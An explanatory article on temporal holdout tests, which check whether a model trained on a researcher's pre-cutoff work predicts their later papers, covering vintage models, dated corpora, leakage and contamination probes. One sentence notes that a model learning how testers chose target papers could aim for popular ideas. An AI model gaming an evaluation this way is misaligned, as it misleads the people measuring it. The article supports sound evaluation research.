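# Temporal holdout tests: can a model trained on a researcher's past predict their later work?

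## What is the test, and why would anyone run it?

In a temporal holdout test, the tester gives a model only material from before a chosen cutoff date and scores its predictions against what came after. Investors have long tested trading rules this way. To test a model of a single scientist, the tester builds it from everything the person wrote up to, say, the end of 2022, then measures how closely it predicts the papers, posts or discoveries that followed (the target work).

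Interest in the test comes largely from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Some people in that field want an emulation of a researcher, meaning a model that produces the work the researcher would produce rather than only copying their style. An emulation would be most useful on questions the researcher has never answered, but then nobody has an answer to check it against. Testing on the researcher's past work avoids this problem, because the problems of 2023 were still new to the researcher in 2022 and the answers are now in print.

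Nobody seems to have published a full test of this kind on one researcher. Most of the evidence comes from tests of its parts, such as forecasts for whole fields or models that pick an author's next paper from a short list.

### Why people want emulated researchers

Alignment has more ideas than people to pursue them. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a post on Anthropic's alignment blog, Wen, Qiu and colleagues call human researchers the bottleneck on progress. One response is to copy the researchers. *Project MIRI as a Service*, named after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment organisation, proposes collecting everything a person has written, training the best available language model further on it, and repeating this when a better model comes out. *Preparing for AI-assisted alignment research* adds that such a model could run in any number of copies and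 work much faster than the person. Its ability would probably level off at about human level, so the gain would come from having many fast copies.

Emulation is no longer the only way to automate this work. The AI agents that Wen and colleagues built imitate no particular person, and they outperformed human researchers on the open problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. The remaining argument for emulation is about trust. In *What if we just simulate a bunch of alignment researchers*, johnswentworth writes that simulated researchers would do no worse than the real ones would have done, and that a model that imitates people is about as well aligned as they are, but also disputes how far into the future such imitation can safely reach. The argument fails if the imitation is poor, so its supporters need a way to measure fidelity.

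### How a language model comes to imitate one person

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. During training, a program adjusts the model's parameters, typically billions of numbers, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This reduces the loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token. The loss is about 0.7 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01. After training on an enormous amount of text, the model can write a plausible continuation of any opening passage, called a prompt.

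A plausible continuation of a prompt is not necessarily a good one. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* gives the example of a prompt about wanting a lot of paperclips. The model continues it with a person going to a shop and buying some, because that is the likely continuation, even though it is a poor plan for getting the most paperclips. This is the intended behaviour for an emulation, which should produce the paper the original researcher would probably write, including its weak points.

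Fine-tuning is more training of the same kind on a smaller, chosen collection of text. The best-known attempt on a single thinker is *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), which describes fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3 on 15 books and 269 articles by Daniel Dennett. The team asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and asked the model each one four times. They then asked 25 experts on Dennett to pick his answer from the five. The experts were right 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing and the 80% the team had expected.

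One of the ten questions shows why resemblance is a poor measure of fidelity. When asked whether anyone could build a robot with beliefs, the model answered that some existing robots already have them, and 11 of the 25 experts took this for Dennett's view. Only five chose Dennett's actual reply, which denied that today's smart machines have beliefs. Schwitzgebel (2025) explains in *DigiDan's "Mistake"* that the model had matched the position Dennett held for most of his career. Dennett grew more sceptical about AI near the end, but those writings were a small share of his work. A judge who looks for resemblance to the collected works will therefore reward answers that reflect an average of the person's past views. The same answer would have failed a temporal holdout test that targeted Dennett's late views.

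A model may fail even to resemble a person who has written a great deal. The essayist Gwern (2025), in *Guardian Angels*, complains that current chatbots imitate Gwern badly despite the many texts available to them, and that GPT-3 in 2020 seemed to do better than the far larger GPT-5.5 Pro in 2026. Gwern blames the later training that gives chatbots their uniform assistant manner. This is one writer's unscored impression, but it suggests that a tester should try more than one kind of model before concluding that a person is hard to predict.

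### The steps, with an invented example

Suppose Ruth Okello, a fictional alignment researcher, studies probes, which are small programs that use the numbers inside a language model to tell true statements from false ones.

1. Choose the person and the cutoff date. The tester settles on Okello and 31 December 2022. By then she has written 18 papers and 70 blog posts. She will publish three more papers in the next two years, and these are the target work.
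2. Build the model from earlier material. The tester fine-tunes a language model on the 88 documents, with drafts and notes if Okello has kept them. Finished papers show little of how their author got there; as *Preparing for AI-assisted alignment research* points out, years of thought can go into ten pages.
3. Pose the task. The tester asks for the titles and abstracts of Okello's next three papers.
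4. Record the predictions. The tester stores them unaltered and fixes the scoring rule before making any comparison. One predicted abstract concerns whether a probe built on English sentences still works in other languages. It proposes translating Okello's old test sentences and expects the probe to work equally well everywhere. The other two predictions are further studies of probes.
5. Compare the predictions with the target work, and with baselines. Okello's first new paper did try English probes on other languages. She collected fresh sentences from native speakers, though, and found that the probes failed on negated ones. Her second paper was about probes too. Her third was a pivot, a move to a topic far from her earlier work: it traced a model's bad behaviour back to particular training documents.

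The emulation got the topic right in two papers out of three. A persistence baseline, which forecasts that Okello will go on doing what she did last, also gets two out of three by predicting "more probes". The question about other languages is better evidence, but the tester needs to compare it with a field baseline, a forecast made from the field's literature without Okello's own record. If half the field was already calling for tests in other languages, the emulation may have learned only the field's trend and nothing specific to Okello.

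The example also separates four things a model might predict: the topic (probes), the question (do they carry over to other languages?), the method (translated or newly collected sentences) and the result. Correctly predicting some of these is much better evidence of fidelity than predicting others. The result of an experiment depends partly on the world, and Okello herself could not have known it in 2022. A perfect emulation of her would not know it either until somebody ran the experiment. A correct prediction of the result would be much stronger evidence in mathematics or philosophy, where a person can reach the result by thinking.

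Existing tests are mostly at the easier end. *MirrorMind* (2025), the closest thing so far to a test on individuals, covers 200 scientists. Its main prediction task gives a model summaries of ten papers and has it choose the one the scientist wrote next. With a memory system built from the scientist's earlier publications, two language models chose correctly 49% and 52% of the time, compared with 37% and 42% without it and 10% by chance. A second task has the model pick out keywords from the next paper, so neither task requires the model to generate ideas itself.

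When a model writes its own prediction, the tester has to measure how close it came to the real paper. A common tool is the embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes from a text so that texts about similar things get similar lists. *HindSight* (Jiang, 2026), which tests ideas for whole research areas, turns each generated idea (a problem and a method) and each real paper into 768 numbers. The usual measure of closeness treats two lists a and b as arrows and takes the cosine of the angle between them, a·b / (|a||b|), which is 1 when they point the same way. Jiang notes that these embeddings mainly capture similarity of topic. The abstract predicted for Okello would probably score well against the real one, even though its result was wrong.

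### Three ways to keep the future out

The steps above don't specify how the tester keeps later information away from the model. Leakage is any route by which that information gets into the test, whether through the model, the question or the scoring.

The most thorough way to keep the target work out of the model is to train a language model from scratch only on text from before the cutoff date, then fine-tune it on the researcher's early work. Such a model is called a vintage model. Fine-tuning an existing model is not enough, because the text it was originally trained on may discuss or quote the target work.

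It is much cheaper to give a current model only earlier documents. *MirrorMind* does this, but its cutoff applies only to the publications supplied for each scientist, and the underlying language models may have been trained on some of the target papers. In Jiang's test, the system could retrieve only papers from before June 2023, and its ideas were scored against papers from the following 30 months, but the language model's knowledge cutoff was December 2023. Jiang calls the six-month gap a safety margin against leakage, but it makes leakage possible, since the model may have been trained on papers from the first six months it was supposed to predict.

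A similar test avoids that overlap. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) uses a model frozen before 2025 and tests it on authors whose first paper in the database dates from 2025. In one version, the model uses each author's other papers to match them to a withheld paper, which is reduced to a combination of concepts. It did so well above chance. But the withheld paper need not be the author's latest, so this tests matching people to work more than predicting what they do next.

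Testing either the vintage model or the current model with old documents is a form of backtesting, a term from finance. An analyst backtests a new trading rule by running it on past prices, such as those from 2010 to 2020, as though each day were the present, and adding up the profit. A common mistake is to try hundreds of rules and keep the one that happened to suit those years. A tester who keeps adjusting an emulation until it predicts Okello's 2023 papers makes the same mistake, and needs to try the method on a second researcher, or on a later period of Okello's career, to find out whether it works.

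The remaining option is a prospective test, in which the tester records the predictions before the target work exists. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) call this the gold standard for forecasting in general, but say researchers seldom use it because the answers can take months or years to arrive. Waiting does remove a form of leakage that no choice of training text can prevent. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a visitor from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040. The answer must be yes, because otherwise the visitor could not yet know how to grade the reply. Questions about scientists can leak information in the same way. If a tester picks Okello because her 2023 paper became famous, and then asks what she did in 2023, the tester has already revealed that she did something worth asking about. But for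 a researcher who publishes one or two papers a year, a prospective test yields very few data points for a long wait.

### Evans's proposal for vintage models

The idea of training models on old text to test prediction owes much to the AI researcher Owain Evans, who set it out in a short talk, *Vintage Large Language Models*. Evans discusses forecasting and invention in general, not copying a particular scientist. The aim is to test methods for turning a raw language model into a good forecaster, such as letting it search for information or reason at length. Researchers could quickly check whether these methods work by trying them on a model trained only on old text.

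Evans's forecasting example is a model trained on text up to 2019 and tested on the years to 2024. How well it would forecast the course of a pandemic that had already begun is a more interesting question than whether it would foresee one. The tester could give it the evidence as it accumulated in early 2020 and compare its forecasts for the next six months with what happened. Human forecasters often went wrong in that period.

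To test invention, Evans suggests training a model on text up to 1989 and having it try to reinvent ideas from the following 35 years that people now know to be good: the web, quantum computing, blockchains, behavioural economics, and the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Behavioural economics and quantum computing are less fair targets than the transformer, which dates from 2017, because a model with a 1989 cutoff could find the beginnings of both in its training text. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published their best-known work in behavioural economics in 1979, and David Deutsch described a universal quantum computer in 1985. A harder version of the test stops the text at 1600, before Newton's laws, probability theory and the theory of evolution.

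The talk also describes a way of scoring that needs no generated paper. A tester can give a vintage model the real text of a discovery, perhaps after some hints, and measure how improbable the text is under the model. This measure is the same loss used in training. For an emulation of Okello, the tester could compare the loss on her real 2023 abstract with the loss on abstracts by other people in her field.

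Evans estimates that a strong model might need 50 trillion words of training text and that a state-of-the-art training run might cost upwards of $200 million. One way to cut the cost would be to train a single model in date order and split it at the cutoff, with one branch continuing on old text and the other moving on to newer text. If the historical collection is small, a weaker model trained only on text from the period could paraphrase it to give a stronger model more to train on. People have since built some vintage models, including one trained on text from before 1931 and described in *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026). But even a perfectly dated archive has what Evans calls a "shadow of the future", because what survives from 1900 depends partly on what later generations thought worth keeping.

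## Can a model be built that knows nothing written after the cutoff?

Nobody has yet shown that a large language model is completely free of text from after its cutoff date, though some models come close. When testers asked a model with a 1913 cutoff about later events, its answers showed some knowledge of fewer than 1% of them. Researchers have traced some of the remaining leaks to misdated documents, and anyone who builds a model of a living scientist will face the same problem.

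Knowledge of later events can make a model seem noticeably better at forecasting than it is. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve small language models, one for each cutoff year from 2013 to 2024, and had them judge whether news headlines were good or bad for a company's shares. When they used models whose training text ended before the year of the headline, a rating one standard deviation more favourable was associated with a next-day return 0.283 percentage points higher. When they used the 2024 model for every headline, the difference was 0.330 percentage points. The 2024 model also does slightly better on general tests, so later knowledge may not explain the whole increase.

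### Collecting text with a reliable date

For a recent cutoff, the usual source is Common Crawl, an archive that has been copying web pages since 2007. Yan and colleagues filter the pages by the date the archive copied them. A page is often older than its copying date, but a page copied in 2015 can't contain anything written after 2015. Most builders use cleaned-up collections that begin in 2013, so that is the earliest convenient cutoff.

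Older text exists mostly on paper. For talkie, the vintage model with a cutoff at the end of 1930, Levine and colleagues gathered 260 billion tokens from English books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose 1930 because American copyright has expired on works from before 1931.

Software had to transcribe all of this from scans, and its errors make training less efficient. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts, averaged over 63 tests. Simple search-and-replace rules that fix common errors raised this to about 70%. Newer transcription programs built on AI models make fewer mistakes but sometimes insert modern facts into old pages, so the team is developing its own transcription system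 for historical text.

Scanning errors hardly matter for a researcher working today, whose papers were digital from the start. Wrong dates do.

### What talkie knows about the years after 1930

Levine and colleagues wrote a program to remove documents containing short sequences of words that would be out of place before 1931, but it missed some. When a user asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin Roosevelt and listed several of his laws, though it put the Emergency Banking Act in 1935 instead of 1933. The finished 13-billion-parameter model can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such facts can come from modern documents misdated in the catalogue, or from introductions and footnotes that later editors added to old books.

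The cutoff is still detectable despite these leaks. The team took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* and measured how improbable each one was under the model. Descriptions of events after 1930 were more improbable than those of earlier events, with the sharpest rise for the 1950s and 1960s and a plateau after that.

To measure how training on old text affected the model's ability, Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computation, but on web pages. The twin did better on average. Removing test questions about things nobody could have known in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and numeracy. The team suspects that transcription errors and the different mix of subjects explain most of the remaining gap.

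Neither model is close to being able to do research. In another experiment, the team showed vintage models a few short computer programs and asked for new ones. All the correct answers were single lines or small changes to the examples. In the best answer, the model turned a program that encodes a message into one that decodes it by changing a plus sign to a minus.

In April 2026, the talkie team hoped to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that summer. In May, talkie's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed only 13-billion-parameter models, and no larger one seems to have appeared since.

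### A leak traced to a catalogue date

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, put more work into filtering. They removed library stamps, catalogue numbers, web addresses and the names of later editors. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and a corpus of 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913, nearly 98% of it from books in Harvard's libraries. Because so little text was available, they trained on it about two and a half times.

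TypewriterLM could nevertheless give 1918 as the year Czechoslovakia became a republic. Luo and colleagues traced this to *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a serial that began in 1882. The catalogue's main date for an ordinary book is the year of printing, but for a serial it can be the year of the first volume, so a volume from after 1918 entered the training data dated 1882. An earlier version of the model had learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably from a late volume of the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which began in 1789. The team has not found the source of a third leak, about the founding of the International Labour Organization in 1919.

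Such leaks are rare. The team asked several vintage models about events from before and after their cutoffs and used a language model to judge the answers. Under the strict standard, an answer had to give the right year and a correct detail that was not in the question. One version of TypewriterLM did this for only one of 1,168 events after its cutoff (0.1%). Under a looser standard that required only the detail, it passed on about seven (0.6%), and some of those may have been lucky guesses.

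But the same version met the strict standard for only 6.2% of the events from before 1913, most of which its training text presumably covered. A model that recalls so little of its training text will also recall little of any later text that leaked in, so its low rate on later events doesn't prove that the corpus is clean. Talkie, which is larger, recalled 34.5% of earlier events on the strict standard, and its answers showed some knowledge of 0.9% of later ones. Luo and colleagues expect leakage to get worse as these models grow, and they point out that their questions cannot detect subtler leaks, such as social attitudes from after 1913.

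Okello's preprints could cause the same problem as the serials. If she posted one in 2022 and revised it in 2024, an archive may return the revised text under the original date. The tester needs the version that existed on the cutoff date. The general training corpus is harder to check, because a single misdated review article could describe her 2023 results, and questions about famous events would not reveal it. Specific probes for such leaks exist, but keeping the article out of the corpus is better.

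### Why the tokenizer needs a cutoff too

Before training starts, the builder needs a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. A common way to make one is to start with single characters and repeatedly join the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces in a large sample of text, until the list of pieces reaches a chosen length. Frequent words end up as one token, while rare words stay in several pieces.

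A tokenizer's list of tokens depends on which words were common in the text it was made from. A tokenizer made from text up to 2025 might well have a single token for "COVID", which one made from text up to 2018 would lack. A model trained on text up to 2018 but using the later tokenizer would therefore have a vocabulary shaped by the pandemic. In *SciTBERT*, Gebhart and Funk (2026) list this as one way later information can enter a model of scientific text. Each of their thirteen models, with cutoffs from 2013 to 2025, has its own tokenizer made only from papers and patents up to its cutoff year. They don't measure how much information a modern tokenizer would have leaked, though it is probably much less than a leaked document would reveal. But it could distort a test that adds up the loss on a researcher's new abstract token by token, because the way new terms are split would depend on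 later events.

SciTBERT models produce embeddings rather than text, so they could not serve as an emulation, but they could help an emulation search the literature. Such search models can leak later knowledge in a less obvious way. Builders often train embedding models to place papers close together if citations connect them. If a paper from 2020 cites two papers from 2015, a model trained on all citations may place the older two close together, although nobody had linked them in 2015. An emulation with a 2015 cutoff that searched with this model would get a hint about which ideas researchers later connected. To prevent this, Gebhart and Funk use a citation only when both documents date from before the cutoff.

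Gebhart and Funk's results also show the risk of relying on a single cutoff. Before the extra training on citations, the 2020 model did far worse than the models for neighbouring years. It scored 27.5 out of 100 on tasks about finding related documents, compared with 39.1 for the 2019 model. Training it again from a different random start did not help. Gebhart and Funk guess that the tokenizer and that year's data interacted badly. A tester who had built only the 2020 model might have mistaken its weakness for evidence that the researcher's work was hard to predict.

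### Teaching an old model to answer questions

Training on raw text produces a base model, which only continues the text it is given. To make it answer questions, builders normally fine-tune it on thousands of examples of requests and good replies. Nearly all existing examples come from present-day people or AI models, so training on them can give the model modern facts, vocabulary and habits.

Levine and colleagues made their first training examples from old books with a regular structure, such as etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and guides to letter-writing. They then had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge talkie's answers to a range of requests, and trained talkie towards the ones it judged better. Talkie's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they fine-tuned it on selected conversations between talkie and another Claude model. They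 admit that this brings in modern influence. After similar training, an earlier version of talkie began to write in the style of online lists.

Yan and colleagues use a stricter method. A current model turns each old document into questions and answers, using only words from that document and a short list of connecting words such as "the" and "because", and a simple program rejects anything else. Luo and colleagues apply a similar rule to the answers but let models write the questions. The restriction doesn't seem to hurt performance much. Yan and colleagues fine-tuned another team's date-limited model on their examples, and it averaged 44.0 on seven tests. The other team's own version, trained on modern examples filtered for dated facts, averaged 40.3.

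An emulation may not need any of this. A tester can give a base model Okello's name, a date in 2023 and the word "Abstract", and let it continue the text. This avoids the leak, but the model cannot take instructions or discuss its answer.

### Where one researcher fits in

A researcher who has written 100 papers of 8,000 words each has produced 800,000 words, or roughly a million tokens. In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) trained PIT-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens of dated web text, a million times as much. They report a speed of about 10,000 tokens per second on each graphics processor (GPU), so a single GPU would process the researcher's papers in under two minutes. The full training run took 28,000 GPU-hours.

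A million tokens is far too little text to train a useful model by itself. A common rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter, so a million tokens would suit a model with 50,000 parameters. Even the hobby model that Cristi Constantin describes in *Making a vintage LLM from scratch* (2026) has 340 million. Mixing the papers into the general training text is not enough either, because at one part in a million they would barely affect what the model writes by default.

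The practical approach is to train a general model first, then train it further on the researcher's papers. The general model supplies English, mathematics and knowledge of the field, and it needs the same cutoff date as the papers. A later cutoff risks leaking information from after that date. If the cutoff is much earlier, the model will lack the literature that the researcher was reading and responding to, and her papers will refer to ideas that were not in its general training data.

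Fine-tuning is one way to add the person. A cheap form, low-rank adaptation, leaves the original model untouched and learns a small correction to it. Much of a language model consists of large tables of numbers called weight matrices. If W₀ is one of these, the method replaces it with

W = W₀ + BA,

where B is tall and narrow, A is short and wide, and training changes only B and A. Take a W₀ with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, as in the work of Kelly and colleagues, together they have only 131,072. The small correction makes the model less likely to lose its general abilities, but may also limit how much it can absorb about a person.

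A small amount of text can change a model's behaviour a great deal. When Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a version of TypewriterLM on 1,030 examples, the share of pre-1913 events for which it could give a correct detail rose from 6.1% to 20.5%. The examples mostly taught it how to answer using knowledge it already had. The Dennett model shows that a person's collected works can be enough to produce a convincing likeness. Whether a million tokens can teach a model how someone chooses problems is unknown.

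The alternative is to put the person's papers in the prompt. How much fits depends on the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. PIT-4B has a window of 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words, enough for a handful of abstracts. TypewriterLM has 8,192 tokens, still less than one full paper. Mistral Large 4, which Gölge (2026) lists among new releases in *Machine Learns*, has a window of 1,048,576 tokens, almost exactly the size of the imagined life's work. But it is a general-purpose model from late 2026, so its training data isn't limited to text from before the cutoff. For now, a tester who wants a vintage model has to rely mainly on fine-tuning and keep the prompt for the researcher's latest abstracts.

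### Costs, and forking a training run

Constantin spent about $80 on the hobby model. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, the computation for PIT-4B would cost about $84,000, far less than the $200 million or more that Evans gives for a state-of-the-art model.

Teaching a current model to ignore what it knows from after the cutoff could avoid these drawbacks. In *TEMPO*, Zhang (2026) trained two models to reason only from information available before a given date, first penalising them for claims that relied on later facts and then rewarding good predictions. On three forecasting tasks, leakage fell from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%. However, the later facts remain in the model and could still influence a prediction without appearing in its stated reasons. In *Vintage Large Language Models*, Evans suggests training a model on text from all periods, with a date on every document, and then asking it for a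 reply from a particular year. Evans does not consider this a true vintage model, because later knowledge may still affect its replies.

Forking, Evans's idea of splitting a date-ordered training run at the cutoff, makes real vintage models cheaper to build when a tester wants several cutoff dates. The builder can fork the run at the end of 2018, for example, and again at the end of 2020, and pay for training on the early years only once.

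Kelly and colleagues did the simplest version of this, saving a copy of the model at the end of each year's text from 2013 to 2024 during a single training run of 28,000 GPU-hours. Twelve separate runs of that length would have taken 336,000 GPU-hours. Yan and colleagues trained twelve models from scratch, at about 2,000 GPU-hours each, but their models have a third as many parameters as Kelly's and were trained on a tenth as much text.

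Training in date order has drawbacks. A model trained only on new text gradually forgets what it learned from older text. *TiC-LM* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model was trained on 114 monthly collections of web pages, one month at a time. Performance on the older months fell substantially unless training kept mixing in some of their text. Copies of a model saved early on have also been trained on less text than later ones. Training usually ends with a long stretch of smaller and smaller adjustments, which a copy saved halfway has not been through. Training that copy further on text from before its cutoff can make up for this, but takes extra computation.

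Forking also conflicts with the advice about tokenizers. All the branches share the tokenizer chosen at the start, so it has to be built from text that predates the first fork, and it will split later terms clumsily. Gebhart and Funk avoided this problem by training every model separately, which was practical because their models have only 149 million parameters.

### Which cutoff to choose

An early cutoff leaves plenty of target work but tends to produce a weaker model. How much weaker depends more on how much good text survives than on the date. Yan and colleagues gave each of their models about the same amount of text, and average scores rose only from 39.4 for the 2013 cutoff to 41.8 for 2024. Going back a century weakens a model much more. On a test of common-sense reasoning, TypewriterLM scored 36.1%, compared with 48.8% for GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model about a fifth of its size. Part of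 that gap is due to style, since the 1913 model gained almost four points when Luo and colleagues had a subset of the questions rewritten in older prose. The shortage of text is worse for smaller languages. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes Polish models trained on just 3.1 billion words from before 1918.

Builders disagree about how much a recent cutoff reduces a model's performance. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025), which presents models with cutoffs from 1999 onwards, says that limiting the text by date necessarily reduces performance. Kelly and colleagues say the sacrifice is "very little" and attribute most of the performance gap to scale. Their results are less encouraging for anyone who wants to emulate a scientist. Their PIT-4B model comes within four points of Google's similarly sized Gemma 3 on common-sense reasoning, but scores 35.1% to Gemma's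 54.9% on a set of harder school science questions. More training might close that gap, but nobody has yet shown that it does.

For a living researcher, the number of later papers available to predict matters at least as much. Okello publishes about three papers every two years, so a cutoff at the end of 2024 would leave only about three to predict by the end of 2026. A cutoff at the end of 2016 would leave about fifteen, but the training text would predate the transformer, and the model would have to predict ten years of work from what little Okello had published by then. As a compromise, the tester could use forking to produce models with cutoffs at the end of 2018, 2020 and 2022, and have each predict the following two years, for about nine papers in all.

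Today's vintage models are weak, so if one failed to predict Okello's later work, the tester still could not tell whether Okello was unpredictable or the model was too poor to predict anyone. Alongside PIT-4B, Kelly and colleagues trained a series of smaller models with 1.5 billion parameters on about a sixth as much text, so a tester could run the same predictions on both sizes. If the larger model did clearly better, the model's weakness would explain at least part of the failure.

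## How can hidden knowledge of the later work be found?

Vintage models are still too weak to do research, so most testers use a current model and then check it for knowledge of the target work. These checks can prove that the model has such knowledge but can't rule it out, because a model may fail to produce a fact when asked for it and still use that fact in a later answer.

### How later information gets in

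Training text is the obvious route, but a tester who checks only the model will miss several others.

- Training data can be newer than the stated cutoff, as talkie's knowledge of Roosevelt's presidency showed.
- Search tools with a date filter can return pages that somebody has since updated. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, found a missile database that passed a filter for November 2021 because it dated from 2017. Its owners had gone on adding launches through 2023.
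- The wording of a question can give away part of the answer. Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaScientist*, compare a model's proposals with papers published from January 2026 onwards, but they take the problem and the challenge from those same papers. This suits their purpose, which is to test solutions. In a test of Okello, it would hand the model her choice of problem.
- The choice of targets can depend on what happened later. Wen, Ma and Liang (2026), in *Priced Guidance*, test models on papers that came top of a daily list on Hugging Face. A score on popular papers may not hold for ordinary ones, and a model that learns how the tester picked them can aim for popular ideas.
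- A judge who knows the outcome can read it into a vague prediction. Wen and colleagues use an LLM judge that sees a summary of the real paper, and they noticed vague phrasing in some of the generated ideas. If an emulation predicted that Okello's probes "may struggle with some sentences", a judge who had read her paper might count this as predicting the failure on negation.

### Estimating where the training text ends

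In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced a way to estimate a model's real cutoff without seeing its training text. They compared the probabilities a model assigns to many versions of the same document, because the version it trained on should get the highest probability.

1. They took 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia pages and collected each one as it stood every month from April 2016 to April 2023.
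2. They measured the model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of each version. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss per token, so a low value means the model found the text unsurprising.
3. For each month, they discarded the highest and lowest 2.5% of the measurements and averaged the rest.
4. They took the month with the lowest average as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

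For three models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text, perplexity was lowest for March 2020, the date of the Pile's copy of Wikipedia. RedPajama's training text included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but its effective cutoff fell in 2019. Such mismatches came mainly from old pages in new web crawls and near-duplicates that cleaning software had missed. FalconRW's training text excluded Wikipedia's own site, but the model's perplexity still dipped around January 2020 because other websites carry copies of Wikipedia articles.

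The team could confirm these explanations because the training data was public. Marone says in Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) that they also tried the method on some closed models but could not verify the findings.

This method is risky for a temporal holdout test because it finds the most common version of a text in the training data, while the tester needs to find the latest one. For example, anyone who had treated 2019 as RedPajama's cutoff would have overlooked more than three years of Wikipedia.

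Researchers still use the method. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) applies the original code to five more models. But the method needs the probabilities a model assigns to tokens, which many companies don't release. *LLMLagBench* (2025) uses a model's answers instead and distinguishes refusals to answer from real ignorance. It reports that many models have several partial cutoffs, left by different phases of training, so a single stated cutoff date can be misleading.

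Related tests look for signs that a model trained on a particular document, such as an unusually low loss. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), tests based on loss do little better than chance when the seen and unseen documents are otherwise alike. If the unseen documents are also newer, a test's result may reflect changes in topic and vocabulary rather than memory. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) reports near-perfect detection of text that appeared many times in the training data, but poor detection of text that appeared rarely. Most research papers probably appear rarely.

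### Asking the model what it remembers

A tester can also give a model a paper's title and ask what the paper contains. For *Priced Guidance*, Wen and colleagues dropped any paper that one of their models could recall from its title alone. They then measured how much guidance the models needed to reach the central idea of each remaining paper. If the models had trained on the earliest papers, they should have needed less guidance for those than for later ones, but the team found no significant trend between May and September 2026.

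Titles reveal a lot, so a model can seem to remember a paper when it has only guessed well. Numbers are harder to guess. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) describes a probe that gives a model a paper's reference and main claim, asks for the effect size, and flags any answer within 0.05 standard deviations of the published value.

The wording of the request also matters. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) describes asking three models for published survey figures, with "unknown" as a permitted answer. The models declined all 180 times. When the prompt demanded a best recollection, two of the models gave figures, with average errors of 7.11 and 7.27 points, compared with 7.65 and 8.84 points under a neutral prompt. This improvement may mean that the two models had stored some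 information about the surveys, even though they declined when "unknown" was allowed.

Even a successful probe may not show which predictions came from memory. *Identity or Evidence?* (2026) examines a life-science benchmark on whether clinical programmes advanced. On 238 items, a model was right 83.6% of the time when asked to recall the record and 84.9% of the time when asked to predict the same outcomes without any evidence. The two sets of answers agreed in 93.7% of cases, which is good reason to distrust the benchmark. But there was no detectable link between whether the model recognised an item and what it predicted, so the tester could not simply remove the recognised items and keep the rest.

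Probes can also produce false alarms. A 2026 study hid most of the experiments in four AI safety papers and asked models to propose them. To check for memorisation, the team showed each model the partly hidden paper and asked whether the model recognised it. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered yes for a paper from December 2025. A critic pointed out that Haiku 4.5 had come out in October 2025, and that Fable 5, a newer and stronger model, had not reported recognising the paper. The team accepted that the probe was poor and suggested that weaker models might be claiming to recognise papers they had never seen.

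They then gave seven models the titles, asked for the authors' surnames, and counted the best of four attempts. No model named any author of the disputed paper. For another paper, three models named four of the five authors, but most of the five had already published a well-known paper on the same subject, which the models could have seen in training. The new probe had therefore detected knowledge of the field. It would be even less suitable for an emulation, which should be able to identify who works on what.

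The critic proposed giving the model the paper's title and authors, asking for as many details as possible, and comparing its answers with those of a model trained before the paper existed. The older model's answers show how much can be guessed. A stronger model might guess better, though, so the most useful details are arbitrary ones that even a very capable model couldn't infer. A model that correctly stated how many native speakers Okello had recruited would almost certainly have been trained on her paper.

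### Auditing what a search returns

A clean model can still find the answer online. To measure how often search date filters fail, El Lahib and colleagues took 393 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were already known. For each question, they had a language model write 10 to 20 searches and collected about 100 pages, with the filter set to the day the question opened. Another language model graded each page from 0 (no relevant later information) to 4 (reveals the answer). It agreed with human readers on 76% of 134 pages.

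Google's filter let through at least one page with major later information for 71% of the questions, and at least one page that revealed the answer for 41%. DuckDuckGo's filter did worse, at 81% and 55%. Leaks were more common with older cutoffs, presumably because the pages had had more time to change. About 46% of the pages Google returned for 2021 cutoffs contained later information, compared with 27% for 2025 cutoffs.

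Leaks also had causes other than updated articles. An article from 2016 included a box of related stories, including one about a missile launch in December 2023. Another page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023, so checking the printed date is not enough. Omissions can also reveal what happened later. A CNN timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which reveals that there was none by 2024. Okello's website could leak in similar ways, for example if every old post appears beside a list of her latest papers.

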